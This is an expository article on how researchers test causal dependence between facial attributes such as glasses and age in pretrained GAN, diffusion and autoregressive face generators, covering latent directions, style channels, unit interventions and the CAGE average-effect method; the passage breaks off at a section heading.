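# Testing which attributes pretrained face generators depend on: causal interventions and spurious correlations

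## What does it mean for a face generator to depend on an attribute?

A face generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of photographs to produce pictures of human faces. Researchers can change its input to give a generated face glasses, a beard or longer hair, but often something else in the picture changes too. Glasses are the standard example. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) altered the input to add glasses to generated faces, then used a second network to score their apparent age. The age scores rose a lot, although the change was meant only to add glasses. *GANalyzer* (2023) describes this link between age and glasses as usual for generators of this family. Two attributes are called entangled when changing one also changes the other.

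An attribute is any nameable property of a pictured face, such as hair length, glasses, apparent age or perceived gender. The experimenter changes the treatment attribute (here, glasses) and measures any change in the outcome attribute (here, age). The generator's rendering of age depends on glasses if changing only the glasses changes the age.

People who edit portraits need to know about such dependences because they want only the edit they asked for. Applications such as FaceApp and Photoshop use face editing, as do virtual try-ons that show a customer in new glasses or a new hair color. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six current tools and counted an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions.

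The damage is harder to see when researchers use generated faces as test data. Suppose they test whether long hair makes a gender classifier less accurate, using pairs of generated faces with short and long hair. If the generator also removed beards when it lengthened the hair, a rise in errors may be due to the missing beards rather than the longer hair.

### What goes into a generator, and what comes out

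A generator is a function from inputs to images. The simplest kind takes a latent code, a list of random numbers written z. Shen and colleagues used codes of 512 numbers. Each new draw of z gives a new face, but no single number in the code is labeled "glasses". Other generators accept labels (glasses yes, male no) along with the random numbers, or take a written description. An image editor takes a source image and a written instruction and returns an altered image.

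Two families of generator matter most here, and *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes both. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing networks. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. Training pushes the generator to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

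Diffusion models generate new images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. They learn to do this by training on photographs to which noise has been gradually added. Most text-guided editors now in use are diffusion models.

Neither kind of training includes information about what causes what. Both favor images that resemble the training photographs, and that resemblance includes which attributes appear together. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists a tendency to induce spurious correlations as one of the basic shortcomings of such models.

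The photographs therefore matter, and three collections come up often. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, which has about 200,000 pictures of ten thousand celebrities. A professional labeling company marked each picture for forty attributes, including "Eyeglasses", "Young" and "Male". Researchers also use these labels to train the classifiers that detect attributes in generated faces. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) prepared CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of 30,000 CelebA images at 1024 by 1024 pixels, for its own generator, usually called PGGAN.

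The third collection, FFHQ, holds 70,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) published it with the generator StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. FFHQ covers a wider range of ages and accessories than CelebA-HQ, though its makers warn that it inherits Flickr's biases.

Glasses are much more common in FFHQ than in CelebA-HQ. *Text-guided Eyeglasses Manipulation with Spatial Constraints* (2023) extracted eyeglass outlines from both datasets and obtained 12,698 from FFHQ (roughly 18% of its images) and 1,341 from CelebA-HQ (roughly 4.5%).

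### Three claims about glasses and age

Someone who says that a generator "links glasses with age" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: glasses and age are correlated in the training photographs, they are correlated in the generated images, or changing the glasses in the generator also changes the age.

Shen and colleagues ran an attribute classifier on each generator's training images and computed the correlation between every pair of attribute scores. In CelebA-HQ, age, gender and eyeglasses correlate strongly with one another, and the people wearing glasses tend to be older men. Such correlations can differ between datasets. Smiling and gender, for example, are correlated in FFHQ but not in CelebA-HQ.

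They repeated the calculation on 500,000 faces generated by PGGAN and found correlations very close to those in the photographs. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, put the correlation between age and glasses at 0.35, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A generator that does its job should reproduce such correlations because, as Karras and colleagues point out, the chance of drawing a given combination of attributes has to match how often that combination occurs in the training data. In their imaginary example, the training data contains no long-haired men, so the map from latent codes to faces has to bend until no code leads to one. This could cause trouble for an experimenter who starts from a short-haired man and moves the code towards longer hair.

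Only an experiment can support the claim about change. Shen and colleagues moved the latent codes of 2,000 generated faces towards more of one attribute at a time and scored the new images for all the others. In PGGAN, adding glasses greatly raised the age scores, but moving faces towards old age barely affected the glasses. This asymmetry could not have been predicted from a correlation coefficient, which is the same in both directions. In StyleGAN, some faces did acquire glasses as they aged.

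### Selecting faces with glasses, and putting glasses on faces

There are two ways to get a set of faces with mustaches. The first is to look through a pile of pictures and keep those with a mustache, which statisticians call conditioning. The second is to paint a mustache on every face in the pile, which is an intervention and is usually written do(mustache = 1).

Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, built a generator that can both condition on an attribute and intervene on it. It first draws a set of labels that fit together as they do in CelebA, then turns them into a face. Conditioning on a mustache gives only men. Under do(mustache = 1), where the experimenter overrides the mustache label and leaves the rest alone, the share of men stays at 42%, the same as in CelebA, and the generator produces women with mustaches. So two attributes can correlate in a generator's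 ordinary output even when changing one does not change the other. But Kocaoglu and colleagues built in this property by specifying in advance that gender influences mustaches and not the reverse. A pretrained generator, which the researcher uses without retraining, usually has no such guarantee, so it needs to be tested.

Glasses illustrate the same distinction. In a made-up set of 1,000 faces, half are old and half are young, and 60% of the old and 20% of the young wear glasses.

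| | Glasses | No glasses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Young | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| All | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the 400 faces with glasses, 300 are old, so P(old | glasses = 1) = 0.75. If we put glasses on all 1,000 faces, their ages don't change, so P(old | do(glasses = 1)) is the overall share of old faces, 0.50.

Suppose an experimenter draws random faces from a generator trained on this population, adds glasses to all of them, and finds that 75% are now old. The generator has reproduced the correlation. The experimenter asked for the same people with glasses on but got the sort of people who usually wear glasses. A result of 60% would be a milder case of the same fault.

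If old people in this population wear glasses more often than young people only because eyesight fails with age, then making everyone old should raise the share with glasses to 60%. A generator that reproduced this causal relation would add glasses to some faces when making them older, but would not make any face older when adding glasses.

PGGAN did nearly the opposite, and the rarity of glasses in CelebA-HQ may be part of the reason. If we change the invented numbers so that 8% of the old and 1% of the young wear glasses, 4.5% of all faces have glasses, as in CelebA-HQ. Then 89% of faces with glasses are old, against 48% of the rest, a gap of 41 percentage points. But the share with glasses is only 7 points higher among old faces than among young ones. A generator that only repeated these frequencies would show the same lopsided pattern that Shen and colleagues measured. This arithmetic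 doesn't prove that PGGAN works that way, but it does mean that an effect in only one direction is weak evidence of a causal one.

### Confounders and average effects

In the example, age directly affects whether a person wears glasses. Two attributes can also correlate when neither affects the other. Gray hair and glasses correlate because both become more common with age, but putting on glasses does not change a young man's hair color. Age is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both attributes and so makes them correlate.

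In picture collections the confounder is often the way in which someone chose the pictures. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, make the point about image classifiers: the hidden factor that ties an irrelevant feature to the label is mainly sample selection. The correlation between smiling and gender looks like a candidate, since a link rooted in biology ought to appear in CelebA-HQ as well as in FFHQ. An intervention removes the influence of confounders, because the experimenter now sets the treatment attribute and its usual causes no longer do. (The formal version of this idea uses structural causal models, systems of equations that state which variable acts on which.)

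Medicine and economics have a second vocabulary for the same problem, and most tests of generators borrow it. Bose, Monti and Grover (2022), in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*, lay it out before adapting it. Each individual i has two potential outcomes: Y₁(i), the outcome with the treatment, and Y₀(i), the outcome without it. The effect on that individual is Y₁(i) − Y₀(i). Averaged over everyone, it becomes the average treatment effect, or average effect for short:

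τ = E[Y₁(i) − Y₀(i)]

Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, because a patient either took the drug or did not, and the other outcome stays unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They can compare a treated group with an untreated one, but the comparison is misleading if the groups already differed before treatment. In the table, 75% of the people with glasses are old, compared with 33% of those without, a difference of 42 points. The average effect of glasses on being old is zero, since each person is exactly as old with glasses as without, so the whole difference existed before anyone put on glasses. A randomized trial avoids this error by assigning the treatment by chance, which makes the groups alike on average.

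### Why experiment on a generator, and what goes wrong

With a generator, the experimenter can observe both outcomes. The experimenter draws a latent code, generates a face, then changes the treatment attribute and generates the face again from the same starting point. The second picture is the counterfactual image. As Bose and colleagues observe, the generator can supply the outcome that we can't observe in the real world. The individual i is now a latent code, Y₁ and Y₀ are the values of the outcome attribute measured in the two pictures, and averaging over thousands of codes takes little compute.

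No time passes between the two pictures, and nothing else influences them. StyleGAN adds separate random noise for fine detail such as the placement of single hairs, but the experimenter can hold that fixed too. To use a photograph of a real person, the experimenter must first find a latent code that reproduces it, and Shen and colleagues note that a perfect match is hard to get.

Face generators are in principle well suited to experiments, but one difficulty is changing only one attribute at a time. An experimenter cannot set "glasses" directly in a latent code the way Kocaoglu and colleagues set a label. The experimenter has to find out which change to the code produces glasses, normally by comparing codes that give faces with glasses and codes that give faces without. But the faces with glasses are mostly old, so the difference between the two groups may include age as well. In Shen and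 colleagues' first experiments, adding glasses changed both age and gender. A rise in the age score could then mean that the generator ties age to glasses, or that the experimenter changed age along with the glasses and mistook the result for an effect of glasses. The score itself may also be unreliable, because the classifier that estimates age also learned from photographs in which glasses and wrinkled skin go together.

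The other difficulty is knowing which links are spurious, meaning that no causal link in the world supports them. Even a clean experiment on a generator can't show this, because it only tests the generator. Bose and colleagues state that the causal structure inside a generator can differ arbitrarily from the structure behind its training data. Some links should be there. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) distinguishes entanglement that comes from biology, such as that between race and skin color, from entanglement that comes from biased datasets, such as that between gender and smiling. A generator that removed the mustache whenever it made a face female would also be following a real regularity, and few people would want that corrected.

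Experimenters cannot tell which kind of link they have found from the size of the measured effect or from the training photographs. Kocaoglu and colleagues note that even for two variables, several causal graphs fit the same joint distribution, so experimenters must either run experiments in the world or make assumptions about which attribute acts on which.

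## Where in a generator can an attribute be changed?

A generator computes an image in stages. In a GAN, a stack of layers turns the latent code into larger and larger grids of numbers, and the last layer outputs the pixels. An experimenter can overwrite the numbers at any stage and let the rest of the network run as usual. The choice of stage matters because an intervention affects only the stages after it. Suppose the early layers of a generator link glasses to gray hair. Adding glasses in a late layer bypasses that link, so the hair may stay dark even though the two tend to appear together in the generator's ordinary output.

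### Moving the latent code

The earliest place to intervene is the latent code. Shen and colleagues intervened there, as did Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. Denton's group trained a PGGAN on 128×128-pixel CelebA images, with latent codes of 128 random numbers.

CelebA's labels belong to photographs, which have no latent codes. Denton and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a network that estimates the latent code that would generate a given image. They drew a code z, generated the image G(z), and adjusted the encoder E to shrink the squared distance between z and E(G(z)). They then used the encoder to turn labeled photographs into labeled codes.

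For each attribute they took 800 codes from photographs with it and 800 from photographs without it. They fitted a linear classifier to 80% of these codes and checked its accuracy on the rest. A linear classifier computes a score w·z + b, and the codes that score zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The latent direction d is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, scaled to length 1. Moving a code parallel to the boundary leaves its score unchanged, while moving it along d raises the score fastest. The altered face is

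G(z + λd)

where λ is the size of the step. Denton and colleagues used values from −1 to 1. A positive λ adds the attribute and a negative λ takes it away.

A flat boundary is an assumption, and they ran a simple check on it for smiling. They sampled new codes from the straight lines between pairs of codes that gave smiling faces. Their smile classifier found a smile in 98% of the new faces, as expected if the smiling codes lie together on one side of the boundary.

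Balancing the photographs can help keep age out of a direction for glasses. Suppose the experimenter keeps only 100 old and 100 young faces with glasses, and 200 old and 200 young faces without, from the invented population of 1,000. Half of each group is now old, so age alone no longer helps tell faces with glasses from faces without.

Denton and colleagues balanced two attributes this way. They wanted to learn whether a smile classifier reacts to makeup, beards or age, so the smile had to stay the same. For every other attribute, they made smiling equally common among the photographs with and without that attribute. They also balanced the label "Male", hoping to separate the many attributes that are correlated with it in CelebA.

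Balancing worked for smiling. On inspection, the altered faces kept the same expression along many of the directions. It worked less well for gender, since the direction for heavy makeup sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed hair length. Two groups with equal numbers of men can still have different numbers of beards, because the men labeled as wearing heavy makeup may be the ones without beards. Balancing also requires enough examples of rare combinations.

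They decided against building a direction for "Male", partly because it would only alter a bundle of features that viewers read as signs of gender. They also warned against causal readings of their results, because they argued that the latent space contains no model of causation. Saying that the generator has learned that aging changes hair color is no more justified than saying it has learned that hair color changes age.

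The same method works for attributes that vary by degree. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a linear regression to find directions for the movements of single facial muscles. It then adjusts each direction to reduce unintended changes to other attributes, as discussed in a later section.

### How large a step

If each number in the code has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then the projection of a random code onto d also has a standard deviation of 1. A step of λ = 1 moves an average face to a projection that about 16% of random codes exceed, and a step of λ = 3 moves it to one that only about one code in 740 exceeds. The generator rarely received codes that extreme in training, so training did little to make it turn them into believable faces.

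This is hard to detect from the length of the code. A typical code of 128 numbers has length √128, or about 11.3. After a step of 3 along d, the length is about √137, or 11.7, which is still ordinary. An experimenter has to check the code's position along d instead, or look at the pictures.

Too large a step makes the image unrealistic, and Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that attribute classifiers give unexpected readings on unrealistic images. For each face, they therefore searched for a step that changed the classifier's raw score for the treatment attribute by a fixed amount, between a quarter of a standard deviation and one standard deviation. They dropped any face for which they found no such step in 20 rounds of search.

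They also started only from faces that showed the attribute slightly or not much, because faces that showed it strongly were less likely to look realistic after the change. These precautions make different methods comparable, but the resulting average effect describes only faces that the generator can alter convincingly.

Editing photographs of real people carries another risk. Wu and colleagues searched for numbers that make the generator reproduce a photograph, and found that giving the search more freedom produced closer copies but worse edits. The freer search settled on numbers that the generator would not have produced by itself, and changing them further caused visible artifacts.

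### Single style channels

StyleGAN generators offer a second place to intervene. In StyleGAN2, a small network turns the latent code z into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers, and each later layer computes its own settings from w. A layer consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the whole picture, and a channel's setting controls how strongly it contributes. These settings are the style channels that Wu and colleagues studied. A StyleGAN2 that makes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 act on the layers that build up the picture and 3,040 act on the conversion to color.

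They first measured how separate the attributes are at each stage, using 500,000 generated faces and classifiers for the CelebA attributes. The score reflects how far each number at a stage relates to only one attribute, with 1 as the maximum. The latent code z scored 0.31, the intermediate code w 0.54 and the style channels 0.75.

One of their two ways of finding useful channels starts from a region of the face. For 1,000 generated faces, they computed which pixels respond when each channel changes slightly, and compared these pixels with a map that marks hair, mouth, eyes and so on. A channel counts as locally active if its pixels overlap most with the same region in most faces, and if the second most frequent region has the largest overlap at most half as often. In the generator trained on FFHQ, 1,871 channels met both conditions, 21% of them for hair and 34.9% for clothes. None of these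 were color-conversion channels. Locally active channels can control very fine details. Among those for the ear, one controls its visibility, another its shape, and another whether it has an earring.

The other way starts from examples of an attribute. Wu and colleagues took the style settings of faces with, say, gray hair and expressed each as a number of standard deviations from the average over all generated faces. They then ranked every channel u by

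θᵤ = |μᵤ| / σᵤ

where μᵤ is the mean of these deviations over the examples and σᵤ is their spread. A channel ranks high if the examples deviate strongly and consistently. Ten to thirty examples were usually enough, compared with the roughly 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative ones that they attribute to InterFaceGAN.

This ranking is a correlation, since a set of people with glasses will also deviate in whatever channels produce beards and wrinkles. Wu and colleagues therefore checked what each of the top 30 channels did before accepting it. They accepted at least one channel for 16 of 26 attributes. Gray hair had one channel, glasses had four and bangs had eight, each for a different style. Some controls were still impure. For example, Wu and colleagues marked the earring channel as entangled with gender.

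They found no single channel for "young", although wrinkles, gray hair and glasses, which all correlate with age, each had their own. This affects any test of whether glasses make a face look older. Moving the latent code can change all of these channels together, while changing a single glasses channel leaves those for wrinkles and gray hair unchanged. If the age score still rises, the cause must be in later layers or in how the age classifier responds to glasses. If it doesn't rise, the earlier stages may still link glasses to age.

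A channel's depth in the network also limits what changing it can affect. The four glasses channels act where the picture is still a grid of 8 by 8 cells, while the gray-hair channel acts later, at 64 by 64. Changing the glasses can therefore influence how later layers draw the hair, but changing the gray-hair channel cannot affect the earlier layers where the glasses took shape.

Wu and colleagues compared methods by changing gender, gray hair and lipstick in 3,000 faces and measuring how much classifier scores for all other attributes changed. Editing a single style channel changed those scores less than using InterFaceGAN's directions did, at every strength they tried. InterFaceGAN's gray-hair direction also added wrinkles. The comparison did not include glasses.

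All 9,088 settings normally come from the same 512 numbers, so they can only occur in certain combinations. Changing one setting by itself almost always gives a combination that no intermediate code would produce, although Wu and colleagues show that moderate changes still give realistic faces.

### Switching internal units on and off

An experimenter can also leave the settings alone and overwrite the channels' outputs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in *GAN Dissection* with PGGAN generators trained on pictures of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. They did not study faces, but later work on faces borrows much from their method. They call each channel of a layer a unit, and the layer they examined most closely has 512 units.

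The first stage, dissection, identifies units that match a kind of object, such as trees. A segmentation network marks which pixels of a generated image show a tree. The unit's grid is enlarged to the size of the image, and the areas where its values exceed a threshold are marked too. The area that both markings share is then divided by the total area they cover together. A high ratio means that the unit is active where trees are, but it may still play no part in drawing them.

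The second stage, intervention, tests for that. Bau and colleagues choose a set of units U and force them to zero, which gives the image x_off. Then they force the same units to a high value, the average they take where the object is present, and get x_on. The average causal effect of the units on object class c is

δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where s_c marks the presence of the object and E is the mean over latent codes and places in the image. Both terms are interventions. The formula compares units forced on with units forced off, and the untouched image does not enter into it.

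An object usually depends on several units together, and 512 units form far too many sets to try them all. The researchers instead assigned each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1, adjusted all the strengths at once to make the effect large while keeping the strengths low, and selected the 20 units with the highest values.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms. The same treatment only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned little about how to draw a scene without the objects that nearly every training picture of it contains.

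Insertion depended even more on the surroundings. Forcing 20 door units on at a single point in a church scene produced a door if the point was on a building, and the door's size, material and style suited the wall. Setting the same units to the same values in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The effect on the network's activations grew over several layers, and by the last layers it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, because later layers had suppressed the door where it did not fit.

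A face generator could behave in the same way. Activating the units for a beard might add one to some faces but not others, depending on what else the layer contains. An average over all faces would hide this difference, so an experimenter would need to report the effect separately for different kinds of faces. A failed insertion would also show that later layers preserve a combination of attributes even when an earlier layer is changed to break it.

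### Swapping parts between two faces

Forcing units to a constant can give them values that never occur together. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) instead copy values from another image. They draw two latent codes, z₁ and z₂, and generate a face from each. Then they run the generator on z₁ again, but at one layer they replace the values of a chosen group of channels with those from the z₂ run. The remaining layers turn this mixture into a hybrid face.

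To see what a group of channels does, they repeat the swap for many pairs and average the absolute change in each pixel:

IM(group) = E |hybrid(z₁, z₂) − G(z₁)|

The result is an influence map, a picture that is bright where the group matters. It resembles an average effect but uses the absolute value of each change, because one donor may darken a pixel that another lightens, and the two changes would otherwise cancel out.

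Besserve and colleagues computed a map for each channel of a generator trained on CelebA, then used an algorithm to group channels with similar maps, without any attribute labels. The results were stable with three groups, which corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. When they ran the grouping twice on partly different sets of channels, over 90% of the shared channels were assigned to the same group both times. Agreement was considerably lower with four groups. Swapping in the face group from a second image put that person's features under the first person's hair, with no visible seam.

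The experiment was repeated with BEGAN, a pretrained generator that produces sharper faces and was trained on tightly cropped portraits. Its three groups were different: one for the hair and background, one for the eye contours, nose and mouth, and one for the eyelids and face shape. A swap had to cover two successive layers to have a noticeable effect, but hair still moved clearly from one face to the other.

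A swap works cleanly when the layer is modular. Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels modular if every state it can take may occur together with every state of the remaining channels. Hair and skin color could have separate modules even if they are correlated in the generated faces, because a common cause in the latent code may set both. Intervening on the hair module would then leave the skin unchanged. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced the resulting image.

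These experiments separate regions better than they separate attributes. Swapping a hair module transfers the donor's hair length, color and style together, so it cannot change length alone. The maps also record changes in pixels, so they can show that a hair module affects the lower face, but not whether it removed a beard or only added a shadow.

### Features inside diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single list of numbers that determines the whole image. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) names several candidates, including the representation of the text prompt and the bottleneck of the U-Net, the network that removes noise in many of these models. A U-Net shrinks the image to a small grid and then enlarges it, and the bottleneck, or h-space, is the narrow part in the middle. Some information bypasses the bottleneck, so an edit there can miss part of what makes up a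 face. The network also runs many times for each image, so the experimenter has to choose when to intervene as well as where.

The simplest edit in h-space resembles a step in latent code. *FLUID* (2025) describes adding a direction Δh to the bottleneck values h_t at each denoising step t, so that the network continues from h_t + Δh.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted finer control over the same bottleneck. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the bottleneck values into a much longer list of features and can convert them back. Nearly all the features are zero for any given image, and each is meant to represent one nameable thing. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict gender from the features, calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and multiplied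 the most influential ones by a constant or added a constant to them.

One of their test models was P2, a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ that takes no text input. About two thirds of the faces it generated were female. They measured imbalance as the distance between the class shares and an even split, so 0 is perfect balance. Scaling the selected features reduced the imbalance from 0.226 to 0.002 for gender, from 0.592 to 0.401 for age, and from 0.718 to 0.447 for race. When they applied the same selection to the raw bottleneck values instead, the gender imbalance fell only to 0.072, and the altered faces resembled the originals less.

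Shi and colleagues also found that one gender feature produces short hair and another a mustache. A feature for turning the head sideways influenced both gender and age, apparently because the pose is common in pictures of older men. This intervention therefore changes perceived gender partly by changing hair and facial hair, so an experimenter could not use it to test whether gender affects hair length. The selected features also isolate gender only as well as the classifier that picked them. Smiles and glasses stay in place in the example images, but the reported similarity scores cover the whole picture.

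Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, asked which layers of a text-to-image model determine an attribute that the prompt doesn't specify. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a classifier to label their gender, age and race, and trained a linear classifier to predict those labels from the internal values of each layer. The labels were easiest to predict after the self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, and harder to predict after the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. To change an attribute, they shifted the values of two to four self-attention layers in the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, much as Denton and colleagues did with latent codes.

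Both groups tested Stable Diffusion, an older text-to-image model. The table gives the imbalance that remained, with lower values for a more even spread.

| Attribute | Unaltered | Scaled sparse features | Steered self-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.133 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.266 |

Scaling sparse features worked better for gender and age, while steering the attention layers worked better for race. These numbers show that the interventions changed the target attributes, but they don't measure what else changed.

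In the second experiment, the model produced too few old people from neutral prompts, so Zaleska and colleagues added prompts such as "a person with gray hair" to get more. A direction for age learned from these images is bound to be partly a direction for gray hair. If applying it turns hair gray, we can't tell from this whether the model itself links gray hair to age, because the added prompts introduced that link.

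*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) intervenes on the representation of the prompt. It trains a sparse autoencoder on that representation and covers 52 facial attributes, including glasses, bangs and hats. Where a generator is changed may affect how cleanly one attribute can be separated from others, since *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) found that attributes generally become more entangled on the way from the prompt to the image features.

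*D-Scope* (2026) steers a single feature in a diffusion transformer, a newer design without a U-Net, but only at the positions that show the target object. Such a mask helps keep an edit clean, but it could mislead a test for dependence because it also blocks changes the generator might otherwise have made elsewhere in the picture.

### When an attribute becomes fixed

Autoregressive generators make an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text. In these generators, whether an intervention has any effect can depend on when it is made. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) measured this in Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as 576 tokens in a 24-by-24 grid, from top left to bottom right.

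Huang runs pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", then copies the internal values from one run into the other over a chosen stretch of tokens and checks whether the attribute flips. For each attribute, the study reports how many tokens from the start must be overwritten before half the pairs flip. Object count needed 48 tokens, object position 84, size 163, color 186 and material 232. Of the attributes relevant to faces, age needed 160 tokens and facial expression 228.

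These figures are rough. The age estimate comes from 10 pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval, 132 to 216, is too wide to show whether age comes before or after color. Layout also came before appearance in two other autoregressive generators. The prompts describe all kinds of objects, and nobody has yet published such a profile for glasses, beards or hair length.

An intervention can also fail because it is applied at the wrong tokens, as happened with color. A linear classifier could read an object's color from the internal values with 67.1% accuracy, where guessing among ten colors would give 10%. Yet adding the corresponding direction to the first tokens overrode the color in the prompt in only 26.7% of trials, no better than a random direction. Adding it along the whole sequence worked almost every time. An experimenter who had tried only the first tokens might have concluded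 that the direction was wrong. A test of dependence therefore has to confirm first that the treatment attribute changed, because otherwise a stable outcome attribute is not evidence that the outcome is independent of the treatment.

The order in which a generator produces tokens can also create one-way effects, because each token depends only on those before it. In a portrait, the hair at the top of the head comes before the chin, so overwriting the hair tokens can change the beard. Overwriting only the chin tokens cannot change the hair above, whatever the generator has learned about hair and beards. To compare the two directions fairly, an experimenter would have to intervene along the whole sequence in both cases.

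## How is the effect of one attribute on another estimated?

An experimenter who can change one attribute still has to measure the average change in the other and determine which attribute affects which. CAGE (Bose et al., 2022) is a method that attempts both. For a pair of yes-or-no attributes such as gender and mustache, it gives one of three results for the generator being tested: gender affects mustaches, mustaches affect gender, or neither affects the other. CausalGAN requires such relations to be specified before training, whereas CAGE tries to find them in an already trained generator without modifying it.

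### From labeled pictures to an average effect

CAGE needs access to the generator's latent codes, an encoder, and a set of pictures that resemble the training photographs and have labels for both attributes. For gender and mustache, the steps are:

1. Encode every labeled picture, which gives a set of latent codes with labels.
2. Fit two linear classifiers to these codes, one for gender and one for mustache, and take a latent direction from each, as Denton and colleagues did.
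3. Draw a large number of new latent codes at random.
4. Move each new code a fixed distance towards "male" along the gender direction, and the same distance the other way.
5. Read the mustache at both positions with the outcome classifier, and subtract one reading from the other.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the roles swapped, moving along the mustache direction and reading gender.

The method uses the labeled pictures only to find the directions and fit the classifiers. It averages the effect over new random codes, because the aim is to describe what the generator produces rather than what the photographs contain.

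Let φ_B(z) be the probability that the classifier for attribute B gives to code z, d_A the direction for attribute A, and λ the size of the step. For face i, the effect of A on B is

τᵢ(A→B) = φ_B(zᵢ + λd_A) − φ_B(zᵢ − λd_A)

Bose and colleagues call this the generative individual treatment effect. Its mean over all the sampled codes is the generative average treatment effect, or GATE:

GATE(A→B) = E[τᵢ(A→B)]

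If the GATE of gender on mustaches were 0.3, the more male version of a face would on average be 30 percentage points more likely to have a mustache than the more female version.

The paper writes the two moved codes as do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), but a step of fixed length does not quite set an attribute. If the boundary between male and female runs through the middle of the codes, moving every code one standard deviation towards "male" still leaves about 16% of them on the female side, because they started more than one standard deviation from the boundary. The GATE therefore depends on λ, which the experimenter chooses. Moving every code to the same position along the direction would come closer to setting the attribute, but some faces would need very large steps.

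### Which attribute is the cause?

To find the direction of the dependence, CAGE compares the average effects of the two attributes on each other:

Δτ = |GATE(A→B)| − |GATE(B→A)|

Changing a cause should change its effect, but changing the effect should not change the cause. For example, turning a man with a mustache into a woman should remove the mustache, but removing the mustache should not turn him into a woman. A positive Δτ therefore means that A is the cause, and a negative one means that B is.

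The formula drops the sign of each effect, so its result is the same whether making a face male adds mustaches or removes them. It also labels only one attribute as the cause, even when each strongly affects the other, as long as one effect is larger. Applied to Shen and colleagues' results for PGGAN, it would label glasses as the cause of age.

Much also depends on where the experimenter reads the outcome. Bose and colleagues allow two kinds of outcome classifier, one that reads the latent code and one that reads the finished picture. Their printed algorithm uses the one that reads the code. The altered code then never has to pass through the generator, and the whole calculation reduces to geometry. The linear classifier for B turns its score, w_B·z + b_B, into a probability. Moving from one end of the step to the other changes that score by

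2λ ‖w_B‖ cos θ

where ‖w_B‖ is the length of the weight vector, which determines how steeply the score rises, and θ is the angle between the two latent directions, each of length 1. With the roles swapped, the change is 2λ ‖w_A‖ cos θ. The angle is the same both ways, so the two effects can differ only because the classifiers do: one may be steeper, or most faces may already lie where its probability is close to 0 or 1.

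In an invented example, a face lies on the boundary of both classifiers, with cos θ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The mustache classifier has a weight vector of length 4, and the gender classifier has one of length 2. Changing gender moves the mustache score from −2 to 2 and its probability from 0.12 to 0.88, an effect of 0.76. Changing the mustache moves the gender score from −1 to 1 and its probability from 0.27 to 0.73, an effect of 0.46. The difference of 0.30 favors gender as the cause. Exchanging the two lengths would reverse this conclusion without any change to the generator.

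A classifier applied to the generated image avoids this problem because the altered code first passes through the generator's layers, which may respond differently to the two changes. But such a classifier can misclassify altered faces.

### The test against random directions

Even a direction that has nothing to do with gender will change the mustache readings a little. To find out how much, Bose and colleagues propose shuffling the treatment labels among the training codes, so that the classifier learns an effectively random direction. They repeat this many times and see where the result from the unshuffled labels falls among the random ones. In the face experiments, they used 100 random directions and a threshold of p < 0.05.

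This test is easy to pass in a space with many dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, so random directions have almost no effect on the outcome. A gender direction that is even moderately aligned with the mustache direction will pass. The test therefore rules out noise in the fitting, but not the possibility that the gender direction is partly a mustache direction because mustaches were more common among the labeled men.

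### What the method assumes

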